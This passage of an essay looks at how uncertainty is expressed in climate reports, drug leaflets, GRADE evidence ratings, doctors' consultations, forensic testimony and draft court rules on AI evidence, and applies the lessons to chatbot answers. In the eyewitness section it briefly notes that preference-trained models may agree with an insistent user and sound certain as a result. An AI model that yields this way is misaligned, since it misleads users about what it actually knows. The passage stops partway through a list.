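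Readers of the IPCC's reports may have to wait until 2100 to learn whether a "very likely" rise in sea level happened, but a developer can collect 100 claims that a model called "very likely" and check them within days. If only 70 are right, the model is misusing the label. A score of 85 is less conclusive, because a model whose "very likely" claims are right exactly 90% of the time would score 85 or lower in about 7% of such tests. A few hundred claims per subject would settle most cases.

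Readers also have to know the scale. Chatbot users are even less likely than readers of climate reports to look up a table, and Budescu and colleagues' participants gained little from having one. A model can easily print the range every time. But if the probability behind it is poor, the range will mislead readers by making a guess look like a measurement. Budescu and colleagues recommend matching the precision of the wording to that of the evidence.

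Following the IPCC's rule about confidence, a model could use probability words only on subjects where its developer has checked its probabilities, and describe the evidence elsewhere. If asked when the Suez Canal opened, it might answer "very likely (over 90%) 1869". If asked whether two rarely prescribed drugs interact, it could report that it found only two small studies and that they disagree, without inventing odds. Medical reviewers grade the strength of evidence in a similar way.

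The IPCC also reserves its scale for key findings. A chatbot's reply may contain twenty claims, and putting a probability range after each one would make the reply tiresome to read and the doubtful claims hard to spot. The model would have to choose which claims matter enough to rate, such as the dose in an answer about a medicine, whereas IPCC authors make that choice after years of discussion.

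## Side-effect words, graded evidence and doctors who say they are unsure

A doctor might say that a rash is "probably" an allergy and prescribe a cream that "may" clear it faster, while the cream's leaflet lists stinging as a "common" side effect. "Probably" expresses the doctor's doubt about one patient, "may" reflects weak studies, and "common" describes the share of users who feel stinging. Medicine has a separate convention for each of these uses, and researchers have tested how lay people understand them.

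### "Common" and "rare" on the leaflet

In 1998 the European Commission published guidelines that fixed the meanings of five frequency words in the leaflets that come with medicines. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of ten randomised trials of these words. Participants read a short leaflet that gave the risk of a side effect as either a word or a number, then estimated the risk as a percentage. Those who read the words gave much higher estimates.

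| Word | Official meaning | Average estimate, compared with people who read a number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 32 points higher |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35 points higher |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11 points higher |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 points higher |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | – |

The scale also has a "not known" entry for side effects whose frequency can't be estimated from the data, much as Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate.

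*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, a type of cholesterol drug. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who read the number instead. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. Since "rare" officially means 0.1% at most, the average estimate was at least 180 times too high among patients who read the word, and about 20 times too high even among those who read the number. A minority of patients may account for much of the overestimate. If four in five guessed close to zero and the rest guessed 90%, the average would still be 18%.

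Regulators couldn't solve this by choosing definitions closer to everyday use, as Budescu proposed for the IPCC, because people don't use these words consistently. *Risk communication in clinical trials* describes a study that gave people a frequency and asked them to choose the word. For a risk of 1 in 200, which is officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common". Yet other people who see only the word "common" take it to mean something like one in three.

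European guidelines now put the word and the number together. A review of what shapes people's side-effect expectations| found two studies in which this produced lower expectations than the word alone. The word may still raise expectations, though. In a trial with 339 people described by Yang and colleagues, adding words to numbers raised the estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, significantly so for four of them. In a survey of 1,003 adults in England| that used the combined format, 45% thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them, although the risk is at most about 1 in 10. Only 8% thought so for an "uncommon" one.

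 That is a sharp drop for two neighbouring grades.

Even among people who had just read a number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct risk in the trials that reported this. People who read numbers were more satisfied with the information than people who read words, and more willing to take the drug. Most of them were only imagining that they were ill, however, and Yang and colleagues found no study showing that better leaflets reduce medication errors or harm.

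Wording can also affect how people feel. In another trial in the same review, everyone took a placebo, and 54.5% of those who read the standard side-effect warnings blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive description of the risks. An exaggerated idea of a risk can therefore affect people even if they take the medicine anyway.

Side effects are one of the easier cases for a language model, because the leaflet often gives the frequency and the model doesn't have to estimate it. If the leaflet lists headaches as "common (up to 1 in 10 people)", the model should keep the number and not shorten the entry to "headaches are common", because the word "common" misleads people. It could safely leave that word out.

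### Grading the evidence

A frequency such as 1 in 10 can come from one small trial or from dozens of large ones. Medical reviewers rate this difference with a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. According to Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, reviewers place the evidence for each outcome at one of four levels of certainty after considering five possible problems:

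- risk of bias, such as flaws in how researchers ran the trials
- inconsistency, when trials disagree
- indirectness, when the trials studied different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter
- imprecision, often because too few people took part
- publication bias, when unfavourable results may never have appeared in print

The rating applies to one outcome at a time, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain and very low-certainty evidence about its long-term harms.

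Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, offer standard statements for reporting such findings. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a review that uses GRADE, matches wording to certainty in this way:

| Certainty of the evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces the risk |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces the risk |
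| Low | The drug may reduce the risk |
| Very low | The effects of the drug are very uncertain |

Other words express the size of the effect. In the scheme that *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces, "probably reduces migraines slightly" means there is moderate-certainty evidence of a small benefit. A reader who knows the scheme can tell both the certainty of the evidence and the size of the effect from the phrase.

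The same scheme allows "likely" in place of "probably". In an IPCC report, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, but in this scheme it means moderate-certainty evidence, with no number attached. A model trained on both kinds of document could use the word in either sense.

Most lay readers don't know the conventions for wording the strength of evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) asked 1,633 people in Germany to imagine they had tinnitus and to read about a made-up drug called Oroxil. The summaries differed only in how they described the evidence.

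| What participants read | Thought the benefit was proven | Thought it was possible | Thought it was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus" | 14.9% | 51.8% | 28.4% |
| "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus" | 11.1% | 50.8% | 29.3% |
| The "may" version, plus three reasons for doubt | 6.2% | 47.2% | 36.9% |

The first two groups' answers were so similar that the differences could be due to chance. The three reasons for doubt were that the studies were small, that the participants had all been exposed to loud noise at work, and that the manufacturer hadn't published all its studies. Even so, people who read these reasons were about as willing to take the drug as anyone else.

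Büchter and colleagues think readers confuse the quality of the evidence with the size of the effect. Someone who reads that a drug helps a few people in every hundred may conclude that it "possibly" helps, however good the studies are. The wording of the confident version may also have contributed, because "can reduce" already sounds like a hedge. GRADE's wording for high-certainty evidence would be "reduces".

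*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRADE's wording with everyday language. The researchers analysed answers from 995 people in the United States and Norway who had read about a trial testing whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The evidence was weak, and the researchers counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as the correct reading.

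| Share who chose the correct reading | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No wording about certainty | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |
| Plain language and a margin of error | 28% | 37% |

Across the two countries, plain language clearly improved understanding, while the effect of GRADE's wording was uncertain. Adding a margin of error undid much of the gain, because more people then judged the evidence "very unsure". This mistake is fairly harmless, and the scoring was strict. On an easier question, the share of Americans who agreed that not enough was known rose from 67% to 89% with plain language.

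Careful wording can also leave readers without an answer. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* examined 4,360 summaries that Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, had written for the public. About 80% had no conclusive message, and in 53% the conclusion was unclear or missing. Much of this may accurately reflect poor evidence, which is common for medical treatments, but patients still have to decide whether to have the treatment.

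A model that finds a GRADE rating in a review can pass it on, which is safer than making its own rating. The German and American results suggest that it should also translate the rating into plain language. "This may help" is too subtle for most readers. "We don't know yet whether this works, because only two small trials have tested it" explains why the evidence is uncertain and is hard to mistake for a statement about the size of the benefit.

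### When the doctor says "I'm not sure"

Evidence grades describe research on groups of patients, but a doctor also has to diagnose the individual patient and may not know the answer. In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018) tested three ways of expressing this uncertainty. They randomly assigned 71 parents to read about a doctor seeing a child with stomach pain. In one version, the doctor said outright that he was "not sure" of the diagnosis. In the second, the doctor listed several illnesses that could explain the pain, and in the third, the doctor named the "most likely" ones.

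Parents who read the outright admission thought the doctor less competent, trusted him less and were less inclined to follow his instructions. Reactions to the other two doctors were similar. This resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people rate advisers lower for being "not sure" but not for calling one outcome "more likely". Each group had only about 24 parents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study measured what parents thought of the doctor, not what they understood. Some parents may have trusted the doctor who said "most likely" more than the one who said "not sure" because they didn't notice the doubt.

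The closest later test, though not a direct replication, is *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025), and its result was more encouraging. In it, 111 members of the British public watched two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor acknowledged uncertainty in one video but not in the other, and about 64% of participants preferred the doctor who acknowledged it. That video worried people about 1.1 points more on a scale from 0 to 10, but didn't significantly change their trust in the doctor or their view of his competence.

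The two studies' findings are compatible. The doctor in Bhise's study admitted doubt bluntly, whereas the one in Cox's explained which illnesses he had considered and what the tests could and couldn't rule out. Cox's participants who preferred the uncertain doctor most often said they liked being better informed, so they may have liked the explanation more than the doubt. They were also mostly over 50 and university-educated.

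Research in real clinics is just as mixed. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies. In one, 550 British patients reported less confidence in doctors who said things like "I don't know", but didn't mind doctors who said they needed to find out more. Older patients with more experience of their doctor were more tolerant. An American study found no link between such statements and patients' ratings. In another, patients were more satisfied with a doctor who expressed uncertainty, but only if the doctor gave them information and involved them in the decision.

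Doctors often avoid telling patients they are unsure. *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* cites a study in which 28% of American trainee doctors didn't mention uncertainty to patients without a clear diagnosis. The consequences can be serious. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes patients with late cancer diagnoses whose doctors had first attributed their symptoms to something harmless, often without discussing other explanations.

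### What a doctor adds to a hedge

A doctor who says "it's probably a virus" can also tell the patient what to watch for and when to come back. Doctors call this safety-netting. It helps because the patient can then find out if the doctor was wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor with the same symptoms, and 20 of them have a serious illness. The doctor tells everyone that it is "probably nothing serious", which is well calibrated, since it is true of 98% of them. But the hedge doesn't discriminate between patients who are seriously ill and those who aren't, because everyone hears the same words. The doctor also tells them to return if they develop a fever. Over the next week, 15 of the 20 seriously ill patients develop one, as do 49 of the other 980. If all of them return, 15 of the 64 are seriously ill, or 23%, compared with 2% at the first visit. Changing the adverb in the hedge could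 not have separated the patients this way. Five seriously ill patients don't develop a fever that week, which is a reason to also give a deadline, such as "come back in two weeks if you're no better".

Doctors can't expect patients to ask for this information. Cox and colleagues point out that many people with a headache won't know that a normal brain scan doesn't rule out one kind of bleeding, so they won't ask about it.

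It is less clear that admitting doubt makes people more likely to follow the advice. In Cox's experiment, people who watched the uncertain doctor were not significantly more likely to say they would return. Most people said they would return whichever video they watched, which left little room for an increase. People may also say they would return without actually doing so.

### The disappearing disclaimer

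Medical disclaimers are a different kind of caution, and chatbots now give them less often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer whenever the model stated that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

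The trend for text is clear, although only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. The paper also reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but the 1.05% is hard to reconcile with its other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and over a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. A simple average across the four image models from 2025 would be about 10%.

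Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so their results don't show that models stopped giving it. They didn't measure hedges either, and a model could drop "I am not a doctor" from every answer but still write "this dose may be too high for someone with kidney disease". They also queried the models through programming interfaces, which leave out any notice that a chatbot's website or app displays around the answer.

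A hedge on a specific claim, such as "I'm not sure this dose applies to children", helps readers see what may be wrong and what to ask a pharmacist. A standing disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and can't give medical advice", doesn't help with this because it appears whether the dose is right or wrong.

The old disclaimers didn't track the risk of error very well. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a factual mistake could be dangerous. When models interpreted images, they added disclaimers more often if the image showed something serious. That is a sensible reason to urge someone to see a doctor, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has misread the image.

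Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers on all medical answers and want them to adapt to how serious the case is. The evidence supports the second proposal better. Liao and Sundar found that a warning icon alone didn't reduce trust in false health information. Biswas and Lin found that people checked more after answers with disclaimers, but those answers may have covered topics people would have checked anyway.

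### Doctors' standards for AI answers

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores health answers against criteria that physicians wrote. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations, and one of its seven themes is how models respond under uncertainty.

Scoring by criteria lets doctors reward a hedge in one conversation and penalise it in another. For example, they might want a model to express doubt about the cause of a vague stomach pain, but to tell someone with crushing chest pain, without hedging, to call an ambulance. A test that checks only the final diagnosis can't make this distinction. But the criteria reflect where doctors think doubt is appropriate, not where the model is likely to be wrong. A model could learn to hedge wherever doctors expect it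 to and still state its own mistakes with confidence.

The best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower. A patient who asks only once may get one of the bad answers. Models were also unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Asking matters for hedging because a doctor can often remove a doubt with a question. If the right dose depends on the patient's age, asking "How old are you?" is more useful than saying "this may not be suitable for everyone".

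### Advice for a patient the model may never see again

A model can easily copy some of these habits. It can give side-effect risks as numbers, explain in plain words why the evidence is weak, ask a question before it hedges, and say which diagnosis is most likely and which others are possible. But a doctor's list of possibilities usually follows an examination, while a model can write an equally professional-sounding list from one sentence about a stomach ache. Parents judged a doctor who gave such a list less harshly than one who said "not sure". If patients judge a chatbot the same way, a list could protect their trust in it even when it has little information.

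The model also lacks a relationship with the patient. Patients who knew their doctor well coped better with uncertainty, and a worried doctor can arrange a test or call the next day. A chatbot usually has no information about what happened unless the user comes back and reports it, so it can't rely on correcting a mistake later.

Safety-netting can still work if the model puts everything the patient needs into the first answer. "See a doctor if you're worried" leaves the patient to work out which symptoms are worrying. For a headache, a better answer might say that tension is the most likely cause, that a sudden and very severe headache or a stiff neck with fever needs emergency care, and that a headache that hasn't improved within a week needs an appointment. The patient can follow that advice without trusting the model's "most likely" or returning to the chat.

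## How forensic experts may state certainty in court

Jurors, like patients, must rely on experts whose work they can't check. An expert who overstates a match can help convict an innocent person, so courts and laboratories limit how certain experts may sound. American courts long favoured a phrase with no agreed meaning. European forensic institutes recommend a number with a verbal label, which makes the expert's claim clearer but is harder for jurors to interpret.

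### "Reasonable scientific certainty"

American experts have often told juries that they hold an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". The phrase seems to have started with a lawyer in a 1935 Illinois case, who asked a witness whether he could determine with such certainty why a boat had capsized. *Use of the Term “Reasonable Scientific Certainty”* (2016) traces this history. It was published by the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Justice Department. In 1969 a federal appeals court linked similar wording to whether judges should admit an expert's evidence, but didn't analyse what the words meant. Neither the federal evidence rules nor the Supreme Court's main decisions on expert evidence require the phrase, though many lawyers and judges came to believe that the law did. In 2014 Hawaii's highest court told trial judges not to insist on it.

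Scientists rarely use the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" outside court, and no field has agreed how sure an expert must be to say it. When the phrase appeared in an arrest warrant in a case about bite marks, a federal appeals court used a legal dictionary to interpret it as "more likely than not", or any chance above 50%. The National Commission on Forensic Science thought jurors were more likely to take it to mean 95% certainty, or even "beyond a reasonable doubt". If an expert used the phrase for opinions with a 60% chance of being right, about eight in 20 would be wrong, while jurors who understood it as 95% would expect only one in 20 to be wrong.

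The commission also objected that "scientific" suggests the rigour of published research when the conclusion may be one examiner's judgment, and that "reasonable" echoes the standard of proof for a conviction. Its other objection was that some experts testify with reasonable certainty that a sample "probably" came from a particular source. This combines a booster with a hedge, so jurors can't tell how certain the expert is.

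In March 2016, 86% of the commissioners voted to advise against the phrase. They wanted experts to describe the examination, the uncertainty in the measurement or data, and the basis for the opinion and its limits. They admitted that this was a first step, because they had no standard wording to replace the phrase. SEAK, a company that trains expert witnesses, quotes their further recommendation that Justice Department lawyers stop using the phrase unless a judge required it.

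### What US examiners may not claim

The Justice Department began issuing rules in 2018 on what its own examiners may write and say, under the title *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports*. A fingerprint examiner may still report a "source identification", meaning that two prints came from the same finger. But the examiner may not:

- claim that the print came from that source to the exclusion of all others
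- call the method infallible or say that it has a zero error rate
- cite the number of examinations they have done as a measure of their accuracy
- claim a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", unless a judge or the law requires it
- give a numerical probability without relevant data to support it

Most of these rules ban boosters, and they may change less than one would hope. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, varied an examiner's phrase for reporting a match, from a plain statement to a claim of near certainty. The phrase had little effect on how likely participants thought the suspect was to be guilty. Participants gave the match less weight when the examiner admitted that he could have made a mistake, whether he said so to the prosecutor or under cross-examination. People already believed that fingerprints were unique and reliable, so a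 stronger phrase added little, whereas the possibility of error was new information.

Judges also screen expert evidence under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 before a jury hears it. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the side offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to jurors. "More likely than not" is the standard for the judge's decision about reliability, and doesn't make an expert's conclusion admissible just because it is 51% likely.

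The official note to the amendment also advises forensic experts to avoid claiming total certainty or reasonable scientific certainty when their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong. It says judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

### A ratio in place of a verdict

In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) says examiners should state how strongly their findings support one account of events over another, and leave the court to decide which account is true.

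*ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), a short version for lawyers, shows why the second account matters. An examiner might report that glass on a suspect's clothes is "consistent with" a broken shop window. That wording addresses only what the prosecution alleges. The glass may be equally consistent with the suspect's story that he broke some bottles in a pub, in which case it doesn't help the court choose between the two accounts.

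The likelihood ratio compares the two:

LR = Pr(findings | first account) / Pr(findings | alternative account)

If the chance of finding this much glass is 80% when the suspect broke the window and 0.04% when he had nothing to do with it, the ratio is 2,000. A ratio of 1 means the findings don't help, and a ratio below 1 supports the alternative. ENFSI gives an illustrative scale for turning the ratio into words:

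| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first account over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| 1,000,000 and above | Extremely strong |

The labels are conventions, and other laboratories use different cutoffs. SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, recommends "moderate support" for ratios from 100 to 9,999. A ratio of 5,000 is therefore "strong" in one system and "moderate" in the other, so experts should give the number with the label.

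To get from the ratio to the chance that an account is true, the court also needs the odds before it heard the findings:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

Suppose a burglar left a shoe print, and the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that the defendant made it. The examiner reports a likelihood ratio of 500, or "moderately strong support". The new odds are 500 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 2, which is a chance of one third. The same starting odds would apply if 1,001 people, including the defendant, were equally likely to have made the print. The burglar's shoe matches, and if one shoe in 500 would match by coincidence, so do the shoes of about two innocent people. The defendant is one of these three people, so the chance that the defendant made the print is about one third.

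If a witness had already narrowed the field to the defendant and ten others, the prior odds would be 1 to 10. The same print would raise them to 50 to 1, a chance of about 98%. The examiner's report would be identical in both cases. A juror who hears "500 times more likely" as the odds of guilt has confused the chance of the findings given guilt with the chance of guilt given the findings, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Examiners can make it too. In Champod and colleagues' burglary example, the DNA on a hammer is about 400 times more likely if the suspect handled it than if his DNA got there indirectly, but the examiner is still not allowed to write that the suspect very likely touched it.

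ENFSI also asks examiners to set out what they would expect to find under each account before they look at the results. Otherwise they could easily persuade themselves that whatever they found was what they would expect if the suspect were guilty. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model chose an answer first and then wrote reasons for it.

### How jurors read the labels

*The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence* (Martire et al., 2013) reports two experiments, with 494 and 411 participants. Participants read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert gave a likelihood ratio in numbers or in words, and the researchers measured how much the testimony changed their belief in the defendant's guilt. Numbers and words had broadly similar effects, and both changed people's beliefs much less than Bayes' rule would.

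Weak evidence of guilt tended to make participants think the defendant was less likely to be guilty, especially when the expert described its strength in words. This "weak evidence effect" is a serious misreading. Someone who thinks guilt and innocence equally likely should put the chance of guilt at 83% after hearing a likelihood ratio of 5. Yet ENFSI's label for a ratio of 5 is "weak support", which a juror may hear as a point for the defence. ENFSI warns examiners about this confusion in a footnote to its guideline, and asks them to add an explanation where a reader might be misled.

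Martire and colleagues' results fit the explanation that jurors expect a prosecutor's expert to offer substantial evidence, and are disappointed when the expert calls it "weak". This reaction is partly rational, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have presented it. But that is a reason to doubt the rest of the prosecution's case, and the finding itself still points towards guilt.

In a follow-up with 404 participants, Martire and colleagues compared numbers, words, a table and a visual scale. Numbers came closest to conveying what the expert intended and best resisted the weak evidence effect. However, Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, found that participants' verdicts followed the strength of DNA evidence regardless of how the expert expressed it, but followed the strength of shoe print evidence only when the expert gave the chance that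 a random person's shoe would match.

The weak evidence effect could also occur with chatbot answers. A user who asks whether a supplement helps with sleep and reads that "there is weak evidence that it does" may conclude that it probably doesn't. No experiment here tested this, and it may depend on what the user expected. A safer sentence would first say which way the evidence points, as in "the two small trials so far both found a slight benefit".

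### Mistakes outside the ratio

The cautious jurors in these experiments may also have had good reason for their caution. A likelihood ratio for DNA usually accounts for the chance that a stranger has the same profile by coincidence, but not the chance that the laboratory mixed up two samples. In the burglary example, the suspect's profile is over a billion times more probable if he left the blood than if a stranger did. But if laboratories wrongly report a match for one innocent person in 10,000, a reported match can't support a likelihood ratio much above 10,000, however rare the profile is.

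Measured error rates put the same limit on fingerprint evidence. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's science advisers, gave upper estimates for the rate of false matches of 1 in 306 in one study of examiners and 1 in 18 in another. Many of the mistakes in the second study may have been clerical. But a method that wrongly declares a match once in 306 comparisons can't justify a likelihood ratio above about 306. On ENFSI's scale, that is "moderately strong support", which sounds much less final than "identification".

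The same limit applies to a language model that reasons its way to a probability. If it misreads one question in 50, the answers it calls "99.9% sure" can't be right 99.9% of the time, even if its arithmetic is perfect. Only a count of how often such answers are wrong will include the misreadings.

### Eyewitnesses and the first answer

Forensic experts can measure a print again, but eyewitnesses rely on a memory that other people can change. Jurors find confident eyewitnesses persuasive, at least until they catch them in a mistake, as the mock-juror experiments showed. Psychologists long warned that this confidence told jurors little about accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that it depends on when and how the police ask. At a first, properly run identification, witnesses who are highly confident are usually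 right, and those with low confidence are much more often wrong. The procedure has five parts:

- The line-up contains only one suspect.
- The suspect doesn't stand out from the others.
- The police warn the witness that the offender may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up doesn't know who the suspect is.
- The officer records the witness's confidence straight away.

These steps keep the witness's confidence based on memory. Without them, it may come from an officer's hint or from a line-up in which only one person fits the description.

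An eyewitness's confidence becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy over time because things other than memory can raise it. In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Bradfield, participants watched a video of a gunman and then picked someone from photographs that didn't include him, so every choice was wrong. Those who were told "Good, you identified the actual suspect" later remembered being more certain and having a better view than the others did. Witnesses' confidence has also grown before real trials. Brandon Garrett studied the trials of 161 people whom eyewitnesses had wrongly identified and DNA evidence later cleared. In 57% of those trials, witnesses said they had not been certain when they first identified the defendant.

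How often a confident witness is right depends partly on how many suspects are guilty. Suppose highly confident witnesses are right 95% of the time when half of all suspects are guilty, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19. If the police put people in line-ups on little more than a hunch, and only one suspect in five is guilty, the odds that an equally confident witness is right fall to 19 × 1/4, or about 83%.

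Chatbot users, like the officer who knows which man is the suspect, often hint at the answer they expect, as when someone asks "The Suez Canal opened in 1859, didn't it?" Training on human preferences can make models agree with users, so if the user keeps arguing, a model's "I'm certain" may reflect that insistence more than anything it learned about the canal. Users can guard against this by asking a neutral question, and asking how sure the model is, before giving an opinion. They can also ask again in a new chat, which removes their earlier remarks (unless the chatbot is set to remember them) in a way that the police can't remove an officer's praise from a witness's memory.

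### Lawyers' ladder of opinions

Lawyers have their own scale of certainty for advising clients. In American tax practice, the strongest opinion is that a court "will" accept a position, followed by "should" and then "more likely than not". Practitioners often put "will" at around 95% and "should" at around 75%, but only "more likely than not" has a settled threshold, at just over 50%. Lower grades, such as "substantial authority", are for positions that have respectable support but may well lose.

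A client's protection from penalties may depend on the grade of certainty, and a firm that writes "will" too freely risks its reputation and a lawsuit. Most readers are other professionals who know which grade each word stands for. A chatbot's user probably doesn't, and could easily take "the deduction should be allowed" as a remark about fairness.

### What the courtroom adds

When an expert testifies in court, a likelihood ratio or a careful opinion is only one of the safeguards that protect the defendant. Few of the others apply to a chatbot's answer.

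| What a court can provide | What a chatbot user usually has |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of the expert's data and reasoning | Sometimes links or a written explanation |
| Cross-examination by a prepared opponent | Follow-up questions to the same model |
| Error rates for the method | Average test scores, seldom for the user's kind of question |
| A judge who excludes unreliable evidence | No one who screens individual answers |
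| An expert for the other side | A second source, if the user looks for one |

Under ENFSI's guideline, examiners record the data behind each probability in a case file that other experts can audit. Disclosure looks the easiest to copy because a model can list its sources and explain its reasoning, but that explanation is more text from the same model. Its tone can also mislead, as Gani and colleagues found.

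A user can also question a chatbot for as long as they like, which no juror can do with an expert. But the user is less prepared than a defence lawyer, who has read the file and perhaps hired another expert, and so knows where the analysis is weak. Someone who has just asked about an unfamiliar drug doesn't know what to ask next, and if the model's first answer was wrong, its later answers may support the mistake just as fluently.

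Error rates are the most promising of these safeguards, because the user doesn't have to do anything to benefit. Garrett and Mitchell's participants gave a match less weight once the examiner admitted that mistakes happen, even when he did so without hostile questioning. A developer could check a model's answers in each subject and have the model report the share that were wrong. Users could see from separate rates for capital cities and for children's doses which answers to look up, which they can't learn from a standing notice. The Justice Department's ban on citing past examinations is also relevant to models, because the amount of text a model was trained on is no better a measure of its accuracy.

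The likelihood ratio itself transfers less well to chatbots. An examiner can leave the prior odds to the jury because jurors have heard the rest of the case. Chatbot users mostly want a conclusion, and the model often knows the base rate better than they do. The ratio is useful when the user has information that the model lacks. Suppose an email that claims to come from a bank has features 20 times as common in scams as in genuine messages. Someone who has just asked that bank to reset a password might start with odds of 100 to 1 that the email is genuine, and would end with odds of 5 to 1. Someone who has never had an account there should delete it. A model that only writes "this is probably a scam" has guessed whether the user had reason to expect the email, which the user already knows.

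When a model is about to write that symptoms are "consistent with" migraine, it can name the main alternative and say which of the two the symptoms fit better. This simpler habit works in almost any subject.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Courts are also deciding how to handle cases where AI effectively serves as the expert. Rule 702 already applies to testimony from a human expert who relies on an AI system, but there is a gap when nobody with expertise testifies, as when a technician runs a facial recognition program and reads out the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. Bellin writes that no American evidence rule squarely prevents this.

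The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 to close the gap. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commentators thought too broad. The committee narrowed it to artificial intelligence in May 2026.

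Under the revised draft, as Furman describes it, anyone offering AI output in place of an expert would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. Ordinarily, a human expert would have to explain how the system produced the result, but in exceptional cases other proof could be enough, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether it was tested in similar circumstances, and whether others could reproduce the output. It also points out that jurors can't watch an AI being cross-examined, and advises judges to consider warning them not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it. Garrett and Mitchell's results suggest that jurors would take more notice of the warning if it came with an error rate.

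Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version of the draft rule is more than three years from taking effect. In May, the committee decided not to seek further comments until technology experts had examined the draft. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

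Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and he would extend this rule, with its existing exceptions for reliable statements, to what an AI told them. The committee thought the present hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal would treat that as a reason to exclude the AI's statement unless something else shows it is reliable.

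## Rules and proposals for how models should hedge

No judge screens a chatbot's answers, so the rules for how sure it should sound come mostly from the company that trains it. OpenAI's published rules are unusually detailed, but even they leave out something a model needs to decide when a hedge is worth adding.

### The developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst:

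1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

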